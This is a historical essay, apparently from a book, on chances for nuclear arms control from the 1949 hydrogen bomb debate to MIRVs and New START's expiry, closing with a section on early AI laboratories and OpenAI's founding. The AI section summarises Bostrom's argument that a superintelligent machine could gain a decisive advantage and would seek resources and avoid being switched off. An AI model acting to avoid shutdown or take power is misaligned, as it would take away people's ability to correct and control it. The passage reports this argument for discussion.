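This advice was less settled than it looked. Nine days before the report, Oppenheimer had written to Conant that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon. On the Saturday of the meeting, Fermi still thought the country had to explore it, but by Sunday he had signed the statement against it. Galison and Bernstein show that the usual picture of two fixed camps, which owes much to the 1954 hearings on Oppenheimer's loyalty, is wrong. Most of the committee had supported slow work on the Super since 1947, and they never explained why they now wanted none. Fermi and Rabi also did not explain why a Soviet hydrogen bomb should release the United States from its pledge if atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. David Lilienthal, now chairman of the AEC, believed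 that without Conant the committee might have favoured the weapon.

The committee met again in early December, and no member wanted to change position. Lee DuBridge, president of Caltech and one of the six, set out the military case in a letter to Lilienthal. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys about 100 times the area. He thought thirty atomic bombs could do the same job as one hydrogen bomb on any realistic target. Making one hydrogen bomb would take materials and reactor time that could otherwise produce about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that hydrogen bombs would destroy only two or three times as much area as atomic bombs for the same cost.

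### Truman's seven-minute meeting

The five AEC commissioners advised Truman on 9 November, three against the Super and two for it. He then appointed a committee of three. Lilienthal opposed the Super, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson favoured it, and Dean Acheson, by now secretary of state, held the deciding vote.

McMahon, who supported the Super, answered the majority's moral argument by asking Truman how one bomb that scorched 1,000 square miles differed ethically from 143 atomic bombs that did the same. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, held that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon and the United States not. After listening to Oppenheimer, Acheson asked an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Oppenheimer and Conant never gave him a good reason to expect this to work. But Acheson's objection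 applied only to unconditional renunciation. Fermi and Rabi had proposed a mutual pledge, and tests that broke it would be hard to hide.

That proposal got no hearing. McGeorge Bundy, who later advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, examined why in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He found no record that anyone asked Fermi or Rabi to elaborate, and no evidence that Acheson studied their idea. The three-man committee's staff did not look at it either. Members of the General Advisory Committee had accepted strict secrecy and gone home, and Rabi later regretted leaving the lobbying to the other side. Oppenheimer probably understood the idea, but he warned George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, that any plan less binding than the American proposal of 1946 would cause too much argument to win approval in time.

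Secrecy limited the discussion in other ways. Kennan did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had. After a senator mentioned the weapon on television and the *Washington Post* reported the debate in November, Truman forbade officials and scientific advisers to discuss it publicly. McMahon privately warned the president that at least one member of McMahon's committee might speak out in Congress unless Truman approved the Super. By 19 January 1950 Truman had read a paper from the Joint Chiefs and found it persuasive.

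On 31 January Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal brought Truman an agreed recommendation to go ahead. Lilienthal had signed reluctantly, and Truman cut short his attempt to explain his regrets. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman did not read the supporting analysis. In an account that Bundy quotes, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. The account comes from Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, who probably heard it from Acheson soon afterwards, so the wording is second-hand. But the exchange is consistent with the Joint Chiefs' paper, which Truman had already accepted.

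When Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, nobody in the room yet knew whether the Americans could. Calculations at Los Alamos during 1950 cast serious doubt on the design that supporters had in mind, and the prospects stayed poor until early 1951, when Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach. The advisers turned out to be right that Soviet scientists could build the bomb. But Truman's question treated that ability as settling the matter, and he did not ask whether the Soviet government might agree to stop if the United States did.

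The day after the decision of 31 January, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who had spied at Los Alamos, had confessed. The news helped persuade him to go further, and on 10 March he secretly ordered preparations for production, before anybody had shown that the weapon would work. Meanwhile, public opinion was moving the other way. In one poll at the end of January, about half of Americans wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union before proceeding. In March, 68% wanted to try for international control first, although more than 60% expected the attempt to fail.

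Galison and Bernstein call Truman's decision virtually inevitable, given his own inclinations, the pressure from Congress and his respect for Acheson. Bundy thinks Truman even chose rightly between the two options he saw, a crash programme and unilateral restraint. He thinks the missed chance was the third choice. He blames this on secrecy, narrow staff work and the hostility between the two sides, which may have pushed Oppenheimer into a flat opposition that was easy to reject. He also blames Truman for leaving others to understand the problem for him.

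### A ban that needed no inspectors

Vannevar Bush revived the idea in 1952. That spring Acheson set up a panel of consultants to consider long-term arms control. The State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list Bush, Oppenheimer and Allen Dulles of the CIA among the consultants present on 6 May. The officials present included Benjamin Cohen, who had helped write one of the staged plans for international control in 1945. Bundy, then a young Harvard professor, was the panel's secretary.

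Acheson had not expected the panel to take up a particular test, but it did. The AEC planned to explode the first full-scale hydrogen device in the Pacific that autumn. The panel wanted to stop this test and bar all others like it while there might still be a chance of an agreement with the Soviet Union.

According to the 1949 report, nobody could be confident that a design would work until they had exploded it, and other countries would probably detect the explosion from outside the testing country. A ban on tests could therefore serve as a ban on the weapon, and a government could check on its rival by sampling the air over the open ocean, as the Americans had done in September 1949. This required no access to Soviet territory, whereas the plans of 1946 had required more than Stalin could safely allow. In the terms used earlier for verification, *v* was close to zero, so an agreement was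 possible even if *s* was very small.

Laboratories could continue their calculations under such a ban, which reduced the danger from cheating. A cheater's first large test would expose the violation, and turning a working prototype into a large stock of weapons would then normally take years. In the meantime the other side could resume its own programme with up-to-date knowledge, and it would still have its atomic bombs.

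The ban had to come before the first test. Once one country had shown that its design worked, it could not unlearn this, and a ban would have preserved its lead. The window had an unusually definite end, and Bush saw this clearly. Bundy wrote that he knew of no one else after Fermi and Rabi who understood it and acted vigorously. That may understate the panel's role, since Oppenheimer and the others had joined Bush in the recommendation. Bundy had been the panel's secretary, so he knew the effort firsthand, but he also had some reason to remember it as a serious chance.

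By 1952 the hydrogen bomb had far more support than in 1949. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, had silenced most open opposition, and the new approach of 1951 had removed the main technical objection. Bethe, who had refused to work on the Super in 1950, had joined the effort, and Fermi had helped with calculations. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the political and strategic strength they expected from the bomb. By September 1952 Henry Smyth, one of the three commissioners who had opposed it in 1949, was sketching ways to exploit the test for psychological effect.

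The people who wanted to wait were also losing their influence. Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge's terms on the General Advisory Committee ended in the summer of 1952, and Truman did not reappoint them. Several scientists had written to Truman to oppose Oppenheimer's reappointment, accusing Oppenheimer of obstructing the hydrogen bomb. Bush still had access to Acheson, but he kept to the rules of secrecy and never took his case to Truman, and nobody else asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. Acheson judged that the test had too much momentum to stop, and Bundy thinks Acheson was almost certainly right.

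Truman may have considered a much shorter delay. The test was due just before the presidential election of 4 November. Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to postpone it until after the vote to keep it out of the campaign, but gave up because AEC advisers thought even a brief delay too wasteful. Bundy says instead that Truman saw the suggestion of a delay as an attempt to let politics interfere with national security. Even in Galison and Bernstein's account, Truman wanted the delay because of the campaign, not to seek an agreement with Moscow.

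The device exploded on 1 November 1952 with the force of about ten million tons of TNT. An official announcement two weeks later, now in the State Department's published records (1952), justified the work by citing "the absence of effective and enforceable arrangements for the control of armaments", although the government had never tried the arrangement that its own panel recommended.

### What waiting would have risked

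Strauss believed that Truman had acted "in the very nick of time", because the Soviet Union tested a bomb involving fusion on 12 August 1953, nine months after the American test. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, replied in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Soviet device drew only part of its energy from fusion and yielded a few hundred kilotons, a kiloton being the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. In November 1952 the Americans had also tested a pure fission bomb of 500 kilotons, which was probably more powerful than the Soviet device. The Soviet Union first tested a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States.

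York then imagined that the United States had followed the committee's advice in 1950 and the Soviet Union had ignored the example. He assumed that the Americans would have improved their fission bombs and begun a crash programme only after August 1953. The table compares his two versions with what happened.

| Test | Actual date | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
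|---|---|---|---|
| American 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| First American hydrogen device | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| Soviet bomb partly powered by fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First true Soviet hydrogen bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

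In the worst case, the first American test would have come between two months before the Soviet one and five months after it. York thought this difference would hardly matter. Production capacity would have counted for more than the test date, and the United States had the advantage there. It would also have had its large stock of atomic bombs, including the 500-kiloton bomb for any target that needed a weapon that large.

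York's American dates assume that scientists would have found a workable design on schedule. That is less certain than the table suggests, because in reality they were stuck for most of 1950. York expected them to do better in 1953, with faster computers, three more years of theory and broader political support. Even if they had taken another year, American atomic bombs would probably have been enough to deter an attack, so his conclusion that waiting carried little military risk seems sound.

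Bundy accepts the case for not developing the hydrogen bomb on technical grounds but not on political ones, because a president who had held back and then had to announce an apparent Soviet breakthrough in August 1953 would have suffered very heavy political damage. This is a serious objection to the majority's advice, but it applies less to a test ban. If the Soviet Union had rejected a public offer of a ban, or agreed to one and broken it, a president could have defended his decision much more easily than if he had held back without making an offer.

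York's most probable version also depends on the claim that the American test helped the Soviet programme. The test showed Soviet scientists that a much better design than their own existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how that design worked. Bethe said in Hirsch and Mathews's *The H-Bomb* (1990) that a competent group could "definitely" have learned from the debris, and that he would expect Soviet scientists to need about three years to use the information. Bush and Oppenheimer had worried about this in 1952. But Bethe was judging what Soviet scientists could have learned, not what they did learn, and a three-year interval is also consistent with independent work.

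Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bomb, gave some evidence in his 1990 memoirs against the claim that debris from the American test helped Soviet scientists work out the design. He recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test, hoping to find traces of it, but a chemist accidentally poured the concentrated sample down the drain. Other Soviet laboratories may have had better luck, but on this evidence the test is more likely to have encouraged the Soviet effort than to have revealed the design through its debris. Encouragement alone could have mattered, because scientists have more reason to keep looking for a solution when they know one exists.

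### Whether Stalin would have agreed

None of this shows that a ban was attainable. Bundy found no sign that Soviet leaders hesitated over the hydrogen bomb, and he did not claim that Stalin would have accepted a ban. Sakharov, who had worked on the bomb since 1948, went further. He wrote that Stalin and Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the programme, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them from pursuing it. In his view, they would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness.

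Sakharov was a young physicist who did not sit in on Stalin's decisions, but he knew the programme from the inside, and his testimony is strong evidence against the majority's hope of leading by example. It bears less directly on a mutual ban. Unlike American restraint alone, a ban would have offered Stalin a way to stop the United States from using its technical lead to get the weapon first. But it would also have left the United States with far more atomic bombs, an inequality Stalin had resisted in 1946. York gave much less than an even chance to his best outcome, in which delay would have left the problem to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control, but he thought the benefit would have been large enough to justify a small risk.

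Stalin died in March 1953, four months after the American test. If Truman had postponed the test until that spring, Eisenhower could have offered a ban to the new Soviet leadership. This counterfactual changes little and concerns an option that a government panel had recommended, so it comes closer to meeting the minimal-rewrite rule than most of the supposed chances in 1946. But by then the Soviet Union was only months from testing its August 1953 device, and the ban that Bundy describes would have prohibited that test. The new leaders would have had to give up a nearly finished weapon while unsure of their positions, and in return the United States would only have cancelled the test of an unproven device. An agreement was possible, but no known evidence makes it likely.

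Two of the four hinge conditions were met in both 1949 and 1952, because the stakes were lasting and somebody understood the choice. Openness is uncertain, since it depended on a Soviet answer that nobody sought. The access condition more clearly failed. In 1949 the idea reached the government only in a single paragraph of a secret annex, and in 1952 it got no further than Acheson. That was enough for the window to be missed, whatever Stalin would have said. An offer would have meant some months of delay and a political fight at home, and the United States would still have been free to test if the Soviets refused.

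## Test bans, non-proliferation and multiple-warhead missiles, 1954–1972

Vannevar Bush's panel wanted a test ban in 1952 to keep anyone from perfecting the hydrogen bomb. By 1954 it was too late for that, but governments had another reason to stop testing, because the tests had spread radioactive debris over people who had nothing to do with them.

### Fallout and the evidence of teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT) but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would hardly react. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was outside the danger zone the United States had declared. All 23 crew members fell ill,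 and one died that September. The Nuclear Museum calls the test the worst radiological disaster in American history. A month after the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing.

Fallout also reached people who lived far from any test. One of its ingredients, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and lodges in children's growing bones and teeth. From the end of 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis, Missouri, collected children's baby teeth. In 1961 the physician Louise Reiss published the first results, which showed that strontium levels had risen in children born as testing increased. The teeth proved that children had been exposed, but not that they had become ill, and scientists disagreed about how much harm such small doses would do. Even so, the evidence was easy for parents to understand, and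 governments could not classify it.

Public alarm alone did not produce a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and exploded the most powerful bomb in history the following month.

### From the Cuban crisis to a treaty

In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. The two governments came close to nuclear war before Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to remove the missiles. In return President Kennedy promised not to invade the island, and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, the crisis convinced both leaders that they had to slow the arms race, and they began to exchange private letters about a test ban.

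On 19 December 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections on Soviet territory, but he would accept only two or three a year. Talks resumed in January 1963 and deadlocked over inspections almost at once. The Americans and British had already offered two draft treaties in August 1962. The first banned all tests and required inspections, while the second avoided the dispute because it allowed underground tests and required no inspections. At the end of May 1963, 34 American senators proposed a resolution in favour of this partial ban, according to a history published by the IAEA, the international agency that inspects civilian nuclear plants.

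On 10 June Kennedy announced that negotiators would meet in Moscow, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev publicly accepted a partial ban on 2 July. The negotiators finished the text in ten days, and the three governments signed it on 5 August, eight weeks after Kennedy's speech.

In 1963 Moscow agreed to much the same partial test ban it had rejected in 1962, so the quality of the draft cannot explain the change. The obvious difference is the Cuban missile crisis, but Khrushchev was also falling out with China, which was working on a bomb and opposed the treaty. Separate talks between Soviet and Chinese officials in Moscow in July 1963 failed. I think the crisis probably made Kennedy and Khrushchev willing to settle for less than they had wanted, and the existing draft let them agree before that willingness faded.

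### Three inspections or seven

Air sampling could detect a test in the atmosphere, but an underground test might release no debris, and its shock resembled a small earthquake. Scientists could not always tell the two apart with the seismographs of the time, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

Khrushchev held that three inspections a year were enough and that any more would be spying, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. He also believed that an American negotiator had privately said two to four would be enough. The Americans denied this. On 1 April 1963, the Americans and the British proposed seven inspections a year and seven automatic seismic stations, according to an official history from the LBJ Library (2025). Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

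Suppose seismographs record 50 suspicious tremors in a year, and 10 of them are secret tests. Inspectors who choose sites at random have about an even chance of finding at least one test in three visits, and about an 81% chance in seven. They would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites. A country hiding a series of tests would therefore have run a serious risk of being caught even with three visits.

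The full ban was closer in 1963 than it had ever been, and a compromise on five inspections is a counterfactual that stays close to the record. But the gap of four inspections was not the only obstacle. The two sides had not agreed on how an inspection would work, and Kennedy needed two thirds of the Senate, where even a partial ban had determined opponents. The Soviet government also saw inspection as a threat to its security, the same conflict between transparency and security that had defeated the plans of 1946. After signing the partial ban, it withdrew the offer of two or three inspections and held that seismographs alone could verify a full ban.

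### What the partial ban stopped

The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground if the debris stays inside the testing country. Strontium levels in children fell over the following years, although France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The treaty did much less to slow weapons development. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised them a vigorous underground testing programme, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Documents collected by the National Security Archive (2013) show that some of these tests leaked radioactive gas and particles across borders.

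All four hinge conditions held for atmospheric testing in 1963, and the people who understood the choice had the power to make it. The partial ban they agreed on may have made a full ban harder to reach, because it removed the harm that had worried the public. Governments did not finish a treaty against all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Kennedy also defended the test ban as a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 he had told reporters that unless efforts to prevent that spread succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. China became the fifth nuclear power in October 1964.

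The superpowers wanted much the same thing on non-proliferation. Moscow particularly feared a West German bomb. In *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (2016), a collection edited by Michael Krepon, Travis Wheeler and Shane Mason, the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long describe a tacit bargain. Washington implied that its troops would stay in West Germany and that the country would never get nuclear weapons, while Moscow indicated that it would respect the Western position in Berlin.

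The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In exchange they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, though the treaty sets no deadline for this.

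The American consultants of 1946 had rejected reliance on inspectors as unsafe, but inspection has worked better than they expected. By 1975 at most seven countries had nuclear weapons or had tested a device: the original five, India, which tested one in 1974, and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons, those seven plus Pakistan and North Korea.

The gap between the 20 nuclear powers Kennedy warned of and the actual nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was describing a danger rather than making a firm forecast, and such estimates relied heavily on which countries could build a bomb, though many that could never chose to. Membership is also a poor test of the treaty, because countries that did not want weapons had the least reason to refuse to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left in 2003, and Iraq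 and Libya secretly pursued weapons while they were members. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

Still, the treaty probably had an effect of its own. Many governments would rather go without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours do too, and inspections give them some evidence that the neighbours are complying. A country that cheats has to work in secret, which is slower and more expensive. The treaty also offered governments a recognised way to give up weapons. South Africa joined in 1991 after dismantling six bombs, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan joined as they gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil. I think the NPT accounts for a substantial part of the result, but nobody can cleanly separate its effect from that of American alliances. Either way, it counts as a window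 used, because officials saw that the number of nuclear states was about to grow and acted while it was still small.

### A missile with several targets

A new weapon soon complicated the treaty's promise of disarmament talks. A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, is one of several warheads on a single missile. After the main rockets burn out, a small steerable stage releases the warheads one at a time, changing course between releases so that each falls on a different target. President Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, partly to overwhelm any Soviet system of anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads.

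MIRVs make it more attractive to strike first. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a missile in its silo. If every missile carries one warhead, the attacker uses up two missiles to destroy one. If every missile carries eight, one missile can destroy four, along with their 32 warheads. Each side then has more reason to fire first in a crisis and to fear that the other will.

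A ban on missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) was easy to verify only until their development flights ended. Radar and satellites could detect several warheads separating during a test flight, but satellites could not show how many warheads a missile in a silo carried. Potter (1977) describes the common assumption that counting them would require an inspector to hold a radiation detector close to the missile. Moscow would not allow that. Once a country had tested its MIRVs enough to rely on them, its rival could no longer verify that it had not deployed them.

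### The year that Washington lost

The United States first flight-tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Four days later Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia, and Johnson had to call off the arms talks he was about to announce. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) cites the view of Raymond Garthoff, an American official involved, that Johnson would have been prepared to propose banning both MIRVs and ABMs. In November Clark Clifford, the outgoing secretary of defense, said the president-elect, Richard Nixon, might need a year to get back to the same point. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969.

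The air force meanwhile kept testing MIRVs. By June 1969 it had flown seven tests and planned 21 more over the next year. Senator Edward Brooke had urged Nixon in April to propose a joint halt to testing with the Soviet Union. Gerard Smith, who headed both the government's arms control agency and its SALT delegation, wanted to freeze missiles, MIRVs and ABMs under the slogan "Stop Where We Are". His agency warned that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to submit the plan, or even to ask the Soviet delegation what it thought about MIRVs.

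In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution by Brooke calling for an immediate suspension of all new strategic deployments, offensive and defensive. That month Nixon's government proposed a ban on testing and deploying multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs), but not on producing them, and required on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed instead to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each offer suited the side that made it, because the Americans had nearly finished testing and could have stockpiled warheads under their plan, while the Soviets had not begun testing and could have caught up under theirs.

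A presidential advisory committee under the lawyer John McCloy had advised that the United States could monitor a ban without the inspections. Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, added them to make sure Moscow refused. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, gives the same explanation in his memoirs, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009). Kissinger wrote that the offer would let the government appear to have favoured comprehensive limits.

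The air force did not intend to wait for an answer. It placed the first Minuteman III, a missile with three warheads, in its silo on 17 April 1970 and put it on alert on 19 August, according to the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center. Testing was complete by that summer.

SALT I, signed in May 1972, combined a treaty limiting each country to two ABM sites with a five-year freeze on missile launchers. Because the freeze did not count warheads, an uneven agreement looked favourable to the Americans. The figures are Kieninger's, and the warhead totals come from a White House letter of June 1972.

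| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers allowed | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine launchers allowed | 656 | 740 |
| Warheads | about 5,900 | about 3,700 |

The ABM treaty had removed most of the original reason for MIRVs, but the United States kept them. Its lead in warheads depended on the Soviet Union not deploying MIRVs too. The Soviet Union began testing them in 1973 and deployed them in 1974 or 1975. Its largest new missile carried eight warheads, so Smith's agency had predicted the number correctly but the date about three years too late. Both arsenals eventually passed 10,000 warheads.

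### Kissinger's regret and the case against a ban

On 3 December 1974, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. This is hard to accept, because he wrote to Nixon in July 1970 that Soviet MIRVs would endanger American land-based missiles. Krepon argues in *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (Arms Control Wonk, 2016) that every important participant knew what would follow, and that Nixon and Kissinger preferred the risk to giving up MIRVs.

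The Nixon administration had reasons for keeping MIRVs. The Soviet Union was adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, while Congress, weary of the Vietnam War, was reluctant to pay for more American ones. Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense, later called MIRVs the only feasible response. In *A New Approach to Arms Control*, a 1983 essay in Time, Kissinger added that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. This excuse is weak, because the administration had forbidden its own negotiators to raise the subject.

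The more serious objection is that Moscow would have refused anyway. Green and Long write that neither side was willing to accept serious limits. The Soviet government approved a MIRV version of its heavy missile in 1969, and a test ban that year would have left the Americans with data from seven test flights and the Soviets with none. William Hyland, a close aide of Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have made the Pentagon accept a MIRV ban and tight ABM limits, and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

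Hyland may well have been right. But Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, Russian specialists writing in the collection that Krepon and colleagues edited, think limits at that time would have made the rivalry far less intense and dangerous. The Soviets were keen to restrict ABMs, and Smith thought a halt to MIRV tests was the one thing they might accept in return for stopping their own missile build-up. Nixon never let him ask them, so nobody can say whether he was right. Access had been the problem in 1952, but this time the president heard the case for a ban from the head of his own arms control agency. The offer his administration made was designed to fail, so it was not an attempt to use the window.

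### After New START

The superpowers did eventually limit warheads. START I, signed in 1991, began to reduce them. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but never came into force. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It also let inspectors check how many warheads a particular missile carried, which Moscow had refused to consider in 1970.

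Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the treaty's central limits while the two countries negotiated. His government wants an agreement that includes China. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but as of December no negotiations are under way.

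In 1964 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal for a freeze because it was behind. For a similar reason, China now insists that the United States and Russia make large cuts before it accepts limits. China has more than 600 warheads and the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

The ABM treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew. The partial test ban and the NPT remain in force. However, Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) warned that the loss of New START could weaken the NPT's credibility with countries that gave up the bomb in return for progress on disarmament. The Arms Control Association wants the nuclear powers to freeze their forces and pledge not to add warheads to their existing missiles. MIRVs allow many American and Russian missiles to carry more warheads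 than they do now, so both countries could expand their arsenals considerably without building another missile.

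## Artificial intelligence before governments took notice, 2012–2022

A few companies and research groups made most of the important decisions about AI between 2012 and 2022, and in the early years their leaders were few enough to meet in one room. During the Cold War, by contrast, governments owned the bombs and missiles, so officials could decide whether to test them.

In autumn 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. They had trained it on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips made for video games that do many simple calculations at once. The main ideas behind the network were decades old, and the result suggested that they had mostly lacked data and computing power. Google hired all three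 researchers within months. In January 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London laboratory that Demis Hassabis and two colleagues had founded in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly every intellectual task.

### Warnings and a meeting in Puerto Rico

DeepMind's founders tried to make a neutral ethics and safety board a condition of the company's sale to Google. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor quoted by the Oxford Martin School, said that Google's offer was probably not the highest and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised the board. DeepMind's health projects got their own public board in mid-2016, but the main board had by then made no visible progress.

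In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people could gain a decisive advantage over them, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. He concluded that people would have to learn to control such a machine before building it, and warned that rival teams in a close race would be tempted to neglect that work. Bostrom was describing a technology's harms while it was still young, which Collingridge thought people could seldom do, but he had no working system on which to test his argument. The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) called the book's effect on the debate outsized, and noted that some would call it fearmongering.

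In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit concerned with large risks, gathered leading AI researchers in Puerto Rico with economists, lawyers and ethicists. It kept the press out and let nobody repeat another person's remarks without permission (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*, 2015). Afterwards many of the participants signed an open letter that called for the "robust and beneficial" development of AI (Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave the institute $10 million for research. Szilard had failed in 1939 because he asked physicists to give up publishing. Signing the 2015 letter did not require AI researchers to give up anything, which helps explain why it won such wide support but did not restrain anyone's work.

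### Altman's proposal

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A non-profit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, and the project would support all regulation.

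Like the Einstein letter of 1939, this email cited a rival's presumed progress as the reason a competing project was needed. The argument is incomplete because, even if nobody could stop AI, people might still have influenced how many laboratories competed to build it and how fast they worked.

Altman did consider how to control the technology. In June he proposed that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, decide how to use it. In October, according to Techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he suggested a safety board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous, with himself and Musk as its first members. Musk replied that governance was critical. In November Altman planned to write a requirement for the board's consent into the bylaws.

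The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 in a public statement that did not mention Google. They described it as a non-profit whose research could focus on human benefit because it had no need to make money (OpenAI, 2015). They wanted AI to be spread as widely and evenly as possible, and thought that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put everyone's interests above its own. They also said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work.

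They also announced funding commitments of $1 billion. Musk had asked for a figure well above $100 million so that they would not sound "hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and had promised to cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI's tax returns show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017.

### What the founders knew about Google

Musk testified in April 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI in 2015 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He also said that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said that OpenAI exists because of that conversation. He was recalling it eleven years later, while suing the company, so the emails are better evidence. They do show that his fear was real at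 the time. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Musk knew more about DeepMind than most outsiders. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, says that Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board, heard its plans and then backed a competitor. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks by uniting the best developers in a single team, an idea people also compared to the Manhattan Project. Both sides therefore wanted one careful project, but each distrusted the other's. OpenAI's founders had some reason for their distrust, since Hassabis's team would have belonged to Google and its safety board worked in private. But they ended any chance of a single project when they started a second laboratory.

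Hassabis warned Musk in January 2016 that giving AI away as open source was "actually very dangerous". Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, agreed in part. Three weeks after the public statement, he told his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for now, partly because it helped with recruiting.

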